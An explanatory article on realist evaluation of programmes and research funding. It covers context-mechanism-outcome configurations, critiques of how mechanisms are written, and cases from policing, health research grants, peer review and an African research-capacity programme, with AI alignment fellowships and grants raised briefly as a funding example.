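# Realist evaluation of research funding, with alignment fellowships, grants and agendas as cases

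## What realist evaluation asks and what a configuration contains

Realist evaluation studies how programmes, such as training courses, grants or policing schemes, produce their results and under what conditions. Two British social scientists, Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley, set it out in their 1997 book *Realistic Evaluation*. It is one of several theory-based approaches, in which an evaluator first writes down how a programme should work and then checks that account against evidence. Many of the early examples come from crime prevention, and evaluators have since used the approach in health, education and international development.

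Pawson and Tilley (2004) wanted evaluators to ask what works, for whom, in what circumstances and why, instead of asking "does it work?" In *Realist Evaluation*, a summary that the British Cabinet Office funded, they compare two ways of protecting teeth. Fluoride in the water supply works on anyone who swallows it. A campaign for brushing twice a day works only on people who notice the advice, accept it and act on it, and some of them will find it boring or patronising, or will like sugar too much. They argue that nearly all social programmes resemble the brushing campaign, because the results depend on how people respond to what they are offered.

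### Why an average can mislead a funder

The usual way to find out whether a programme works is to compare people who went through it with similar people who did not. The difference between the two groups' average outcomes is the programme's average effect. That may be all a funder needs to know before running the same programme again in the same place for the same sort of people. To decide whether to fund it for different people or in a different place, the funder also needs to know how the effect varied and why.

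In an invented example, a year of paid research training raises the chance of still doing research two years later by 20 percentage points for trainees who have an experienced supervisor. It lowers that chance by 8 points for trainees without one, because they gave up other work and then lacked direction. In the first city, three quarters of the trainees have a supervisor, so the average effect is 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 8, or 13 points, and the programme looks like a success. The funder copies it in a second city, where only a quarter have one, and the average effect is 0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 8, or −1 point. The funder could not tell from the 13-point average how much the effect depended on supervisors, even though the first evaluation contained no mistakes and the second programme was not badly run.

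The UK government's *Supplementary Guide* on realist evaluation, updated in July 2025, warns that officials who do not understand how a programme causes its effects may extend it to other areas, lose the benefit, and have no obvious way of telling why.

Real cases are messier, as a well-known series of American police experiments shows. In Minneapolis, researchers randomly assigned the police response in 314 incidents of domestic assault and found that arrest cut repeat offences over the next six months by nearly half. Many police departments moved towards arrest as their standard response. Five other jurisdictions then ran their own versions of the experiment. According to an early synthesis of all six studies, the arrested men reoffended more than the others in three studies and less in the other three.

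A good part of this apparent disagreement between cities seems to have come from researchers selecting cases and counting offences differently, rather than from context. In a 2001 analysis for the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, criminologists pooled 4,032 incidents from the five later experiments and applied the same definitions and measures to all of them. The effect of arrest no longer differed significantly from site to site, and they found no sign that arrest raised the risk to women. According to interviews with victims, about 36 per cent of arrested suspects offended again, against 48 per cent of the rest. In police records the reductions were smaller and not statistically significant.

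So a funder has reason to distrust a hastily invented context as much as an average reported without context. The comparison of sites also leaves open the possibility that arrest affected different groups of men differently within every city, even though the cities' overall figures looked much alike. Researchers at some of the sites had reported that arrest reduced reoffending among men with jobs and increased it, or had no effect, among men without jobs.

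### Two ideas of what a cause is

The longer question rests on an argument about causation. On one view, people never observe a cause at work, only that one event regularly follows another. They infer a cause when the later event is more common after the earlier one than without it. Comparing a treated group with an untreated group is a careful way of making that inference. TASO's *Realist Evaluation*, a briefing from a British centre for evidence on access to higher education, credits the 1997 book with the label "successionist" for this view and with the complaint that such comparisons strip out context. The evaluator tries to balance differences between people and places across the groups, when those differences may determine whether the treatment has any effect.

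The rival view is generative causation, in which a thing or a person has some power to act and does so when conditions allow. Westhorp (2014), in *Realist Impact Evaluation*, illustrates this with a tennis ball that falls when released in air but rises when released under water. Gravity and buoyancy act on the ball both times, and the surroundings determine which is stronger. A tennis ball weighs a little under 60 grams and takes up about 150 cubic centimetres. That much air weighs about a fifth of a gram, and that much water about 150 grams. Someone who had watched ten thousand balls fall in air, but didn't know about the two forces, could wrongly expect a ball released at the bottom of a swimming pool to stay there. Knowing the forces makes it possible to predict, without a test, that the ball will also float in olive oil.

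A funder would like to be in that second position about a programme. The standard social example is a car park where the owners install security cameras and car crime then falls. Pawson and Tilley offer several explanations. The cameras may film thieves in the act, so that the police arrest them, or thieves may see the cameras and stay away. An evaluator can separate detection from deterrence by counting the arrests that came from the footage and working out how much of the fall they could explain. Or drivers may feel safer, so more of them use the car park and their coming and going puts thieves off. In that case, crime should be lower when cars are constantly arriving and leaving than when the car park is full and still.

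These explanations need different conditions, so a buyer of cameras needs to know which is right. Detection needs an operator who is watching and police who can arrive in time, while deterrence needs thieves who think they will be caught, and that belief can wear off. Town-centre cameras worried local youths only until they worked out where the cameras pointed and how slowly the police came. Observers saw some of them stage mock fights in front of the cameras to waste police time. Two car parks with the same fall in crime in the first year could therefore have quite different crime rates by the third.

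The two views differ less in practice than in the textbooks. Every test in the car park is a comparison, either of busy hours with quiet ones or of arrests with the total fall in crime. None of these tests would show whether car crime was falling across the city for some unrelated reason, so the evaluator also needs a similar car park without cameras. Pawson and Tilley accept a mechanism when it explains the pattern of results better than any rival explanation proposed so far, and they admit that there could always be more rivals. This is weaker support than a good randomised trial gives for an average effect, but it leaves the evaluator with a claim that a funder can check in a new place. TASO points out that the 1997 book did not reject experiments altogether. Pawson and Tilley wanted experimenters to trigger the mechanism under study and keep other things from interfering with it, much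 as a physicist would.

### The parts of a configuration

Realist evaluators write their explanations as context-mechanism-outcome configurations. A configuration is a testable statement that joins one or more contexts, mechanisms and outcomes.

A *mechanism* is what a programme offers together with how people respond to it, and this combination brings about the outcome. In the car park, the mechanism is the camera together with a thief's fear of arrest, not the camera alone. Pawson and Tilley compare mechanisms to the works of a clock, which move the hands from behind the dial. One activity can set off several mechanisms, some of which may be unwelcome. A school breakfast club may feed hungry children before lessons and also give a few of them somewhere to plan misbehaviour.

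A *context* is a condition that affects whether, or how strongly, a mechanism operates. Pawson and Tilley warn against recording only a place or a type of participant. In their example of prison education, whether classes help a prisoner give up crime may depend on whether he is off drugs, whether he is tired of prison, whether the education staff can keep the culture of the wings out of the classroom, and whether he has a home and a willing employer after release. His age or the name of the prison is at best a rough stand-in for conditions like these. Only the features of the setting that alter how the mechanism works belong in the configuration.

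An *outcome* is any result of a mechanism, intended or not, including results for people outside the programme. Westhorp gives the example of free school tuition. It may bring poor children into school, as intended. It may also make their parents feel they have no right to question the teaching, since they no longer pay for it, and it may increase segregation by prompting richer families to move to private schools. An evaluator who counted only enrolments would record a success and miss the other two outcomes.

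The *programme theory* is the whole set of configurations that describe how a programme is supposed to work. Evaluators call it "initial" before testing and "refined" afterwards. It usually needs several configurations because different people respond to the same offer in different ways. BetterEvaluation's *Realist evaluation*, an online guide to the method, suggests writing the findings as paired statements: in this context, this mechanism operated for these people, with these results, while in that context, a different mechanism operated.

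Such a statement is worth carrying to another programme if it is general enough to transfer and specific enough to test. Evaluators call this a *middle-range theory*, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for ideas that sit between the small working hypotheses of a single study and an attempt to explain all of social life. "Incentives matter" is too vague to test, and "The Tuesday group liked the vouchers" may be true but is no use elsewhere. An example of a middle-range theory is that an incentive works better the more it is worth to the person and the easier it is to obtain.

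Pawson and Tilley apply that proposition to a scheme that gave poorer smokers two weeks of free nicotine patches. Many poor smokers buy untaxed tobacco on the black market, so they save less by quitting than planners might suppose, and the savings come later, to households that already have many debts. An evaluator applying the same proposition to a research grant would ask what the money is worth to an applicant who has other offers, and how many weeks the application takes.

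### The "eye-opener", phrase by phrase

Punton, Vogel and Lloyd (2016), in *Reflections from a Realist Evaluation in Progress*, give a compact configuration that they call the "eye-opener". It comes from their evaluation of Building Capacity to Use Research Evidence, a UK-funded programme for policymakers in Africa and Asia. In slightly different words, it runs:

> When training in the use of evidence covers a person's everyday work, it can help them see how evidence would be useful to them, and they then use it more in their job.

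The first word, "where", limits the claim to some trainees and implies that others on the same course, with the same trainer, will change little.

The context is "a course deals with things that a person does every day at work". It describes the fit between the course and the trainee, so two officials at neighbouring desks can be in different contexts. Recording the context as "Kenya" or "the health ministry" would hide that difference. An evaluator can establish the fit before the course begins, from job descriptions or by asking, which guards against deciding afterwards that the course must have suited whoever did well.

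"Training in the use of evidence" is an activity, and Punton and colleagues say that a training course is not a mechanism. Saying that a course took place does not explain why anybody behaved differently after it.

The word "can" also matters, because a mechanism may exist without operating. Westhorp's example is gravity, which exists whether or not anyone lets go of a ball.

The mechanism is to "open that person's eyes to what evidence would do for them", which is narrower than learning. A trainee could pass a test on appraising studies and never see any use for it. An evaluator looking for this mechanism would want trainees who can name a particular task, such as a briefing they had to write, and explain how the course changed their view of it.

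The phrase "and they go on to" expresses the causal claim that the recognition leads to the change. If many trainees use more evidence but none of them describes any such recognition, the outcome has occurred but the configuration is in doubt, because something else must have produced the outcome.

Finally, the outcome is "use it more in their job". Higher test scores or positive feedback forms would not count. Because the outcome is an increase, the evaluator also has to find out how much evidence these people used beforehand.

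Westhorp gives a plainer form for a first attempt, "if we do x, y will happen, because of z." For the eye-opener, this becomes "if we train officials to use evidence, they will use more of it, because they will see what it does for their own work." Without the "because", the statement is only a plan of action. Changing the "because" produces a rival configuration. Perhaps the officials use more evidence because their managers sent them on the course and now expect to see studies cited. Both versions predict more use of evidence in the month after training, but only the first predicts that the increase will last after those managers leave. To turn the short form into a full configuration, the evaluator adds for whom and under what conditions the "because" holds.

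Punton and colleagues also have a longer version of the eye-opener, with a separate entry for the design of the training. The course has to be practical and interactive, and it has to reach people who can apply it directly. The context becomes some outside pressure or motivation to apply the training, together with the trainees' existing wish to use evidence. This moves the fit between course and job from the context to the design, which is reasonable because programme staff can choose whom to train. But the mechanism now includes trainees putting the training into practice, and the outcome is that they apply its principles at work, so an evaluator who saw one official behave differently could count that as evidence of both. The short version is better for testing because it is easier to refute.

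Evaluators develop a configuration through repeated testing. They first draft it from programme documents, earlier studies and conversations with the programme's designers and staff. They then gather whatever data bear on the draft, which may include administrative records, interviews and measurements before and after. To test it, they mostly compare groups inside the programme, checking whether the people it identifies as likely to benefit did so, and for the stated reason. They keep, amend or drop the configuration accordingly, then repeat the process in the same programme or in another that relies on the same idea. Pawson and Tilley say that the result is always provisional, because a test can support a theory about a programme but cannot prove it.

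### Fellowships, grants and agendas in AI alignment

AI alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems do what their builders and users intend, and to find out when they do not. Charitable foundations, AI companies and governments pay for this work in several ways. A *fellowship* gives selected people a stipend, supervision and a research project for a fixed term, often a few months. A *grant* is money for a person or an organisation to do stated work. Grants range from a few months' salary for someone changing careers to enough to pay for a team and its computers. A *research agenda* is a set of linked problems and methods that researchers pursue because they expect it to lead to a stated goal. In mechanistic interpretability, for instance, researchers study the internal workings of a neural network to learn how it arrives at its outputs.

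Fellowships and many of the smaller grants are *capacity building*, meaning that the funder wants more or better researchers rather than a particular result. The funder's position is similar to the invented case of the two cities. Suppose that most graduates of a fellowship go on to work in alignment, and someone proposes a copy of it in another country. The supervision may have made the difference, or the fellowship's name on a CV may have, or the selectors may have picked people who would have gone into alignment anyway. Each explanation gives a different forecast for the copy. An agenda is even harder to judge, because its goal may be many years off and researchers take up or abandon a line of work for reasons that have little to do with who is paying. Can anyone evaluate these fellowships, grants and agendas by naming the mechanisms at work and the contexts they need?

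## Writing a mechanism that explains more than the activity does

The mechanism is the hardest part of a configuration to write, and evaluators often put an activity there instead. *What is this thing called a mechanism?* (Lemire, Kwako and colleagues, 2020) reviewed how realist evaluators define and apply the word. *Methods in realist evaluation* (Renmans and Castellano Pleguezuelo, 2023) reports that many of the mechanisms found in that review were components of the programme or things its staff did. An evaluator who lists "mentoring" as the mechanism has named the activity but hasn't explained why it works.

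Renmans and Castellano Pleguezuelo searched the journals in early 2021 and found 283 realist evaluations. The evaluators reported contexts, mechanisms and outcomes explicitly in only 167 of them. In 102 they linked the three using a single mechanism per configuration, which is the usual advice. A configuration that follows this advice can still be poor, because its single mechanism may be an activity.

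### What the programme supplies and what people make of it

In *What's in a mechanism?*, Dalkin, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2015) suggest a remedy. They arrived at it after getting stuck while evaluating a scheme for people in the last year of life at 14 general practices in one part of the UK. Staff kept a register of patients nearing death so they could plan care around each patient's wishes. All 14 practices registered fewer people with other illnesses than with cancer, and the gap was most noticeable in care homes. The evaluators could not decide whether the context was the unpredictable course of illnesses other than cancer, care homes in general, or a register that was awkward to use for such patients.

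They settled the matter by writing the two halves of a mechanism separately, as a *resource* that the programme supplies and a *response* in what people think or feel. Dalkin and colleagues call the response "reasoning" and write the configuration as:

M (resource) + C → M (reasoning) = O

The programme brings a resource into an existing context, people there respond to it, and the outcome follows. Here the resource was the register and the context was an illness with an unpredictable course. Staff responded with anxiety about registering someone who seemed fairly well, and they did not want to overfill the register. The outcome was that they registered fewer of these patients.

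A manager who knew only that "the register" worked badly for care-home residents might send staff on a course about filling it in. If anxiety is the cause, the course will do little, and clear permission to take a patient off the register might do more.

The same study led Dalkin and colleagues to question Pawson and Tilley's comparison of a mechanism to gunpowder, which explodes when a spark reaches it unless it is damp or loosely packed. Because of this comparison, evaluators tend to write that a mechanism "fired" or did not. But the anxiety in the general practices grew and changed as a patient's illness progressed, and staff with more experience of illnesses other than cancer felt less of it. Dalkin and colleagues therefore prefer to compare a mechanism to a dimmer switch.

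Treating the response as a matter of degree gives the evaluator a stricter test. If anxiety keeps patients off the register, the most anxious staff should register the fewest patients, and mildly anxious staff should register more than them but fewer than staff who aren't anxious. If the strength of the response is unrelated to the size of the outcome, the mechanism is probably wrong, even if everyone interviewed mentions feeling anxious.

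Not all realists like the split. For *Feasibility and desirability of a realist CMOC database*, Renmans, Westhorp and colleagues (2024) asked 22 experienced realist evaluators about it while trying to build a collection of published configurations for beginners. Nearly all thought it was one of several acceptable ways to describe a mechanism. Some objected that resources, unlike mechanisms, can be measured, and that in practice people fill the resource half with pieces of the programme. Others could not tell a resource from a context.

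Pawson himself has added to the confusion. *Mechanisms, contexts and points of contention* quotes a passage from his 2013 book that lists things successful programmes do, such as recruiting carefully and offering encouragement. He calls all of them mechanisms because he sees them as resources that can influence people's reasoning.

The panel could not agree on names either. Renmans and colleagues showed its members a published configuration in which patients with similar illnesses attended appointments together, compared experiences and came to feel more capable. Of the ten who answered, four called the mechanism "social comparison" and one did not know. The other five gave five different names, including "reciprocity" and "social solidarity". After 27 configurations and much disagreement about which were good, Renmans and colleagues abandoned the collection. Their experience suggests an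 evaluator should spend little time on the label and describe the mechanism in a full sentence, so that somebody else could look for it.

### Four questions for a draft mechanism

A draft is ready for testing when the evaluator can answer these:

1. Who responds?
2. To what?
3. Why?
4. What would we see if they did not?

"Mentoring" answers only the second question, and so does "my mentor" when an alumnus of an alignment fellowship is asked what made the difference. "Staff felt anxious" answers the first and perhaps the third. The fourth question takes the most work, because the answer has to be a finding that could appear in the data and contradict the evaluator's explanation. For the register, that finding would be that experienced and inexperienced staff enrol the same share of patients with heart failure.

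A study can define mechanisms well and still not state them well. Cooke, Gardois and Booth (2018), in *Uncovering the mechanisms of research capacity development in health and social care*, define mechanisms as the responses that a programme's active components stimulate in participants, which is what Dalkin and colleagues would want. They then drew eight programme theories from 36 conceptual papers. Some of their labels, such as "make a difference", point towards a response, but "release resource" does not. One of the if-then statements they extracted as raw material is, in effect, that if investment is inadequate and the incentives are wrong, organisations cannot keep up their research capacity after a project ends. That is very likely true, but it lacks the "because" that Westhorp asks for, since it does not describe anyone's response.

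### Four weeks of paid research time

*Outcomes of a funding initiative to promote allied health research activity* (Hilder, Mickan and colleagues, 2020) evaluated a small grant at an Australian health service. The grant was open to about 880 allied health professionals, such as physiotherapists, dietitians and speech pathologists. It paid for someone else to do a clinician's job (known as backfill) for up to four weeks while the clinician did research. Applicants filled in a two-page form and needed their manager's endorsement. A research fellow at the health service then helped them plan the work and deal with obstacles. The average cost per application was about AUD 8,080.

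Thirty-four people won the grant between August 2014 and February 2017. Hilder and colleagues invited 13 of them to an interview and spoke to ten, all of whom had little or no research experience. All four who used the time to write up a paper finished it. Of the four who planned to apply for ethical approval, two submitted an application during the funded time or soon after. Seven of the ten said they had gained confidence, knowledge and skill. Three had trouble keeping their research going.

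Hilder and colleagues explained these results with four configurations:

| Context | Mechanism, as published | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The team leader seems to support research, and research infrastructure is available | Given time to access support | Research outputs, skills and opportunities; a better research culture in the team; sometimes a change in clinical practice |
| The clinician is doing a research degree | Motivated | The same |
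| The clinician has specialist skills | Backfilled by less experienced staff | Co-workers seem to carry a heavier load |
| Two clinicians from different professions apply together | Difficulty coordinating their time | Difficulty making progress |

They treated a mechanism as any factor that helped or hindered an outcome, so almost anything useful or annoying could count as one. The entry in the last row hardly differs from its outcome.

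"Given time to access support" is a resource. A manager could confirm it from the roster without talking to the clinician. The interviews do contain a response, though. One participant said that the research fellow broke the work down into next steps, which made it "more achievable". That suggests a rewritten configuration:

> Where a team leader openly approves of research, clinicians who get paid cover and regular meetings with a research fellow come to see their project as a series of manageable steps, so they finish one and start another.

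If clinicians did not respond this way, those who took the four weeks but rarely met the fellow would get as much done as the rest. An evaluator could also ask people before and after the meetings what they had to do next, and see whether the answers became more definite.

In a rival configuration, the free hours alone produce the output. A clinician who already knows how to write a paper would need an empty month and no change of outlook, so output should rise with the number of days of cover and stop when the cover stops. The study offers some support for both explanations. Seven people reported gaining confidence and skill, but two stalled for lack of time once the four weeks were over. With ten novices at one health service describing their own progress, Hilder and colleagues could not have separated the two explanations. The difference matters to a funder because if the hours matter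 most, the research fellow is not essential, but if the sense of manageable steps matters most, two weeks of cover with good meetings might do nearly as well as four weeks without them.

"Backfilled by less experienced staff" is a staffing arrangement, and here the missing response belongs to people outside the scheme. Hilder and colleagues did not interview the co-workers. They report what the grant holders believed had happened to them, along these lines:

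> When a new graduate covers a post that needs rare skills, colleagues take over the cases they do not trust the graduate with, so their workload rises until the clinician comes back.

If colleagues did not respond like this, the difficult cases would wait. One participant described something like this, having returned to find parts of the job not done. Caseloads and waiting lists for those weeks would show whether colleagues took on the extra work or it piled up. If colleagues took it on, the funder could pay for a more experienced locum. If it piled up, the funder could pay for some time to catch up after the research leave. Hilder and colleagues also suggest that the extra load might put other clinicians off applying. This deserves a separate configuration, since people who never applied would not appear in interviews with grant holders.

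The configuration about research degrees is better, because "motivated" describes a response and the interviews give a reason for the motivation. One of the three degree students spoke of university deadlines, and another said that without the PhD the project would barely have progressed after the paid weeks ended. These students made progress whether or not they thought their team leader supported research.

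But the resource missing from the entry turns out to be a deadline that the university supplied. The grant may have added useful hours or very little, and Hilder and colleagues say they cannot know what the students would have achieved without it. People who sign up for a research degree may also be unusually keen before they start, in which case their motivation would be part of the context and the deadline would have caused nothing. Dates of drafts and submissions would help test this, because if the deadline matters, work should bunch up just before it, including in months when the student had no cover.

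Hilder and colleagues recommend that clinicians with a substantial project consider doing it as part of a degree. A funder could instead set its own deadlines, but a grant holder who misses one loses much less than a student who fails to get a doctorate, so the deadlines might well have less effect.

### Fifty changes to peer review

*What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* (Recio-Saucedo, Crane and colleagues, 2022) is a realist synthesis, which applies the method to published studies instead of to one programme. The researchers analysed 96 publications and 36 web sources on how funders choose which proposals to fund. Sixty of the publications yielded configurations, covering 50 interventions that the researchers sorted into ten groups.

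Several of the results are useful to anyone who runs a grant programme:

- An Australian health research centre limited applications to 1,200 words, and applicants needed seven days on average to prepare one. The US National Institutes of Health cut the research plan in its main grant application from 25 pages to 12.
- Panels that met remotely gave scores similar to those of panels that met in person. The US National Science Foundation spent $38 million on in-person panels in 2011, and a pilot of virtual meetings pointed to savings of $5 million a year.
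- In a randomised trial, an 11-minute training video made reviewers agree more closely when scoring summaries of proposals.
- The National Science Foundation limited how many proposals each institution could submit. This reduced its own workload, but universities then had to hold internal competitions, and researchers complained that the burden had moved to them.

Recio-Saucedo and colleagues think shorter applications are perhaps the one change every funder could adopt. They did not assess the quality of the publications, and they found no evidence that any of the 50 interventions had improved peer review across research funding as a whole.

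Their definitions make it hard to go further. They define contexts as the areas of peer review where people commonly saw a need for change, and mechanisms as the high-level changes that funders then made. One of the contexts is "unnecessary burden on applicants". Presumably every funder that shortened its forms had that problem, whether or not the shorter forms helped, so it cannot explain why they would help in one case and not another. One of the mechanisms, "shortening applications", is a general description of the intervention "shortening the research plan from 25 to 12 pages", and doesn't explain why either should work.

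The Villum Foundation, a Danish funder, removed applicants' names and track records from short proposals and gave each reviewer a "golden ticket", which let them pick one proposal for funding even if it did not meet the official criteria. Investigators under 40 won a third of the grants. Recio-Saucedo and colleagues record the mechanism as playing down track record and promoting reviewers' autonomy. They leave out of the mechanism, and mention only in their narrative, that applicants felt more confident about proposing risky ideas and that reviewers enjoyed concentrating on the research. Their source is an interview with Thomas Sinkjær of the foundation, so the evidence of applicants' confidence is second-hand.

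At least three mechanisms could be at work. Applicants may send in bolder ideas because a thin CV won't count against them. Reviewers may receive similar ideas but judge them differently when they cannot see who wrote them. Or a single enthusiast may use a ticket to rescue a proposal that the rest of the panel would have turned down. A funder could test the first by asking outsiders to rate the novelty of proposals from an anonymous call and an ordinary one. It could test the second by having two panels score the same proposals, one with names and one without. The effect of the tickets is easier to assess, since they accounted for 31 per cent of the grants in that round. A funder that copied only the anonymity would miss whatever the tickets contributed.

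Another experiment, at the National Science Foundation, gave each applicant seven competing proposals to rank. Applicants whose rankings were honest and close to other people's earned bonus points for their own proposal. The division that ran it got keen reviewers for little administrative effort, and their reviews were reportedly as good as those of outside experts. Such a bonus could make applicants read carefully, or it could make them guess what everybody else will say. Both responses produce agreement between reviewers, and Recio-Saucedo and colleagues could find no other measure of quality in the study. A careful reader would rank a good but unusual proposal highly, while a guesser would mark it down. Some people at the foundation worried that rewarding consensus would discourage innovative ideas.

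The trial of the training video comes closer to what a realist needs. The trained reviewers scored more consistently and also spent longer studying the criteria. The extra time is observable evidence of their response, as it suggests that the video persuaded them to take the criteria seriously. If they had scored more consistently without spending longer on the criteria, an evaluator would have had to reconsider that explanation.

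### A separate slot for the intervention

Activities end up as mechanisms partly for a practical reason, which is that a three-part configuration has no other place for them. Punton and Vogel (2020), in *Keeping it real*, added the intervention as a fourth part and wrote their configurations as C + I + M = O. In the longer version of the "eye-opener", from the same evaluation, the intervention part held the design of the training. This part covers whatever the programme controls, which leaves the context for things it does not control, such as the trainees' attitudes.

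Another of their configurations shows why it is useful to specify a mechanism. Their literature review had suggested that "champions" spread the use of evidence inside government, so in the first year they wrote the mechanism as leadership by committed senior officials. In the second year they noticed that some projects were creating champions. Programme staff had helped officials build a tool or policy that incorporated evidence, and other people could then see the benefit. By the third year the configuration was roughly as follows. Outside experts work flexibly alongside officials (intervention) on a high-priority policy or a problem that officials recognise (context). Colleagues see from the result how evidence can improve the quality of their work (mechanism), and they adopt the tool or copy it elsewhere (outcome).

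The phrase "in a flexible way" turned out to be important. Nobody could predict which reforms would attract political support, so projects had to be able to change course. The British aid department's contracts often made that difficult because they tied projects to milestones. Listing flexibility as part of the intervention made it clear that the funder could change it. The department built flexible management into a £17 million successor programme.

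Some experts on Renmans and colleagues' panel have doubts about extra slots, and one complained that very detailed configurations are harder to turn into general lessons. Renmans and colleagues also relay the point that it can be unclear where an added item belongs. For example, a cash bonus raises an employee's income, which changes the context, but it may also give a feeling of achievement, which makes it part of a mechanism.

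For a funder choosing between designs, a separate slot for the intervention is probably worth having, provided the evaluator distinguishes the intervention from the resource. At the Australian health service, the intervention was the application form, the backfill and the research fellow. The resource was whatever reached a particular clinician, which might be four quiet weeks in the library or a few hours between interruptions. A separate slot won't fix a badly specified mechanism, however. Recio-Saucedo and colleagues had a column for interventions, but their mechanism column still contained changes to the process.

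### Porter's objection

All of this assumes that the explanation lies in how people respond. Sam Porter, a nursing researcher, thinks realist evaluation is careless about this assumption. *The uncritical realism of realist evaluation* (Porter, 2015) argues that evaluators must clearly distinguish social structure from agency. Structure is the rules, positions and shares of resources that people find already in place, and agency is what they choose to do about them.

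Porter returned to the subject in *Evaluating Realist Evaluation*, a reply to Pawson. He quotes a passage from the 1997 book that describes mechanisms as "people's choices and the capacities they derive from group membership". The word "mechanism" therefore covers both agency (the choices) and structure (the capacities that come with group membership). Porter also finds the book inconsistent about context, which it treats as having causal powers in some places and as a passive set of circumstances in others. He proposes a new category, "contextual mechanisms", for the causes that were at work before the programme began.

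According to Porter, Pawson said that Porter had misrepresented him. Pawson allowed that the new category might be valuable, but he had three reservations: his own model already made it "abundantly clear" that contexts exist before a programme and have causal powers; formulae encourage mechanical thinking; and "conceptual musing" does not help an evaluator work out the dynamics of a particular situation. Porter agreed about the formulae but pointed out that he had not invented C + M = O. He rejected the third reservation and wondered why Pawson would raise it, having spent much of his own career musing on contexts, mechanisms and outcomes.

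Porter and Pawson also disagreed about values. Porter worried that evaluators accept a policymaker's idea of success and overlook people the policy harms. Pawson replied that researchers should aspire to be objective, and that people will judge the same result differently. One person may see a job-creation scheme as a success because it recruits the unemployed, while another sees it as a failure because most of the jobs are part-time and short-term.

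Dalkin and colleagues offer a sensible compromise on structure, making its place in a mechanism depend on the size of the question. Someone explaining how a society changed will look for mechanisms in its institutions, while someone asking whether a fitness programme makes its members healthier can look at how the members respond. Research funding falls awkwardly in between. A grant is small enough for individual responses to matter, but hospitals, universities and the job market determine much of what a grant holder can do.

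Porter's distinction is therefore useful, with or without his new category. One of the ten clinicians in Australia abandoned a study because the health service could not find anyone qualified to cover the post. An evaluator determined to find a response might write that the clinician "became discouraged", and the funder might then offer encouragement. An evaluator who asked the four questions would see that nobody responded to the grant, because the paid time never arrived. The shortage of qualified staff belongs in the context, and the clinician needed a locum.

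## Drafting configurations and testing them with interviews

A funder's grant proposals and progress reports tend to list what the money will buy and the expected results, without explaining why anyone would respond to the funding. Two studies of research training in Africa, both published on 20 August 2025 with Meshack Nzesei Mutua as lead author, show how evaluators try to supply that explanation. In one, the researchers drafted theories about a large health-research programme, and in the other, they tested a theory about a different programme by putting it to the people involved.

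### Seven documents without a mechanism

DELTAS Africa (Developing Excellence in Leadership, Training and Science) is a $100 million programme that pays for health research and training. Wellcome, a British charitable foundation, and the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office fund it. In its first phase, from 2015 to 2021, it supported eleven research consortia. Mutua, Harding and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting initial programme theories for a health research capacity strengthening initiative*, looked at one part of the programme, its attempt to make universities better places to do research.

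Programme staff gave the researchers seven documents, including funding proposals and a theory of change, which is a funder's outline of how activities should lead to results. None described a mechanism, so they turned to published work, screened 414 records and kept 32 papers covering 26 initiatives. Nineteen were empirical studies, and the other 13 were commentaries in which people reflected on running such a programme. Every paper mentioned at least one context, mechanism or outcome, but none connected the three.

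Mutua and colleagues sorted their findings into a table with columns for contexts, mechanisms and outcomes. They admit that realists generally discourage this, and they used the table only as a starting point. It listed seven contexts, five mechanisms and eight outcomes. The most common context was a university's research policies, systems and culture (17 papers), the most common mechanism was "ownership" by university leaders (12), and the most common outcome was better research management (13).

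Such a table isn't yet a theory, because it doesn't predict anything that a finding could contradict. Taking one item from each column gives 7 × 5 × 8, or 280, possible configurations, and the table fits all of them equally well. For example, "protected time", "motivation" and "staff retention" may each appear in a column, but lecturers may stay because there are no other jobs, and feel motivated for some other reason.

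The number of papers behind an item helps little in choosing among the 280, because Mutua and colleagues counted results that a programme had measured together with those its staff hoped for. For example, eleven papers named better health or policy as an outcome, but mostly as a long-term goal that nobody had yet documented.

Separate lists also appear in finished evaluations. For *Understanding 'context' in realist evaluation and synthesis*, Greenhalgh and Manzano (2021) read 40 realist studies and protocols published in 2018. They found that a synthesis on teachers learning from their peers had one set of hypotheses for mechanisms and another for contexts, and that nearly all its findings amounted to "this works better when X is present". Other studies joined the items with arrows but didn't explain the links. A study of a Singapore hospital, for example, reported that teamwork and "communication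 agents" led to better-coordinated care of pressure sores, but didn't explain how either one helped.

A study of clubs for HIV patients in South Africa found that patients who got on well with their club's facilitator kept taking their medicine because they trusted the facilitator and felt supported. Other researchers could test this explanation by checking whether patients who distrust their facilitator drop out more often.

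### The three initial theories

Mutua and colleagues wrote four draft theories from their columns and then interviewed four people from the team that had designed DELTAS. They finished with three initial theories:

| The university | What the programme supplies | Expected response | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no established research policies and poor infrastructure, but its leaders feel they own the effort | Grants and partnerships that support better infrastructure and equipment; advocacy for research policies | Staff feel motivated, incentivised, empowered, and challenged or inspired to improve their research practices | The university adopts the policies, and its infrastructure and equipment improve |
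| Complies with research policies and has good infrastructure | Grants and partnerships for sharing resources; specialised training and mentoring for new researchers | Staff feel motivated, incentivised and empowered | More staff stay; research, funding and research culture grow; research improves health and policy |
| Has equitable partnerships, lasting funding and a stable political and economic environment | Grants and partnerships for sharing money, expertise and infrastructure | Partners and staff feel trust, respect and peace of mind | Partnerships, management and governance get stronger; research improves health and policy |

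The policies in question include protected time for research, career paths for researchers, and rules on research integrity, bullying and harassment.

Parts of this are almost true by definition. In the first theory, grants that pay for equipment lead to better equipment, and the lecturers' motivation adds little to the explanation. The policies are more interesting because someone has to choose to adopt them. One designer described a university that was "challenged and inspired" by another university to adopt its policy on research integrity. But the other university also supplied its template and helped adapt it. Perhaps the template saved the adopting university the work of writing a policy. If so, other universities would adopt a policy just as readily if they were emailed the template and had no partner to inspire them.

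The same three responses (motivated, incentivised, empowered) appear in both the first and second theories, so they cannot explain why the outcomes differ. Mutua and colleagues deliberately kept the theories general because they feared that a separate mechanism for each policy would produce an unmanageable number of theories. That concern is reasonable, but an evaluator would have to make the three responses much more specific before testing them.

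### When a mechanism becomes part of the context

In their first draft, Mutua and colleagues classed the leaders' ownership as a mechanism, meaning a response to something the programme offers. The published papers suggested that vice-chancellors and deans come to feel a programme is theirs when it addresses local needs and they have a say in how the money is spent. But the designers said that a programme needs the leaders' support before it can change anything, so the team moved ownership to the context.

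Both versions can be right at different times. Suppose a vice-chancellor is indifferent to a new programme until she gets to choose which laboratory it will refit. Two years later she defends the programme in budget meetings. Her support began as a response to the programme, but it is now an existing condition for anyone who proposes a new research post. Mutua and colleagues themselves say that ownership may become context as a university's research capacity improves.

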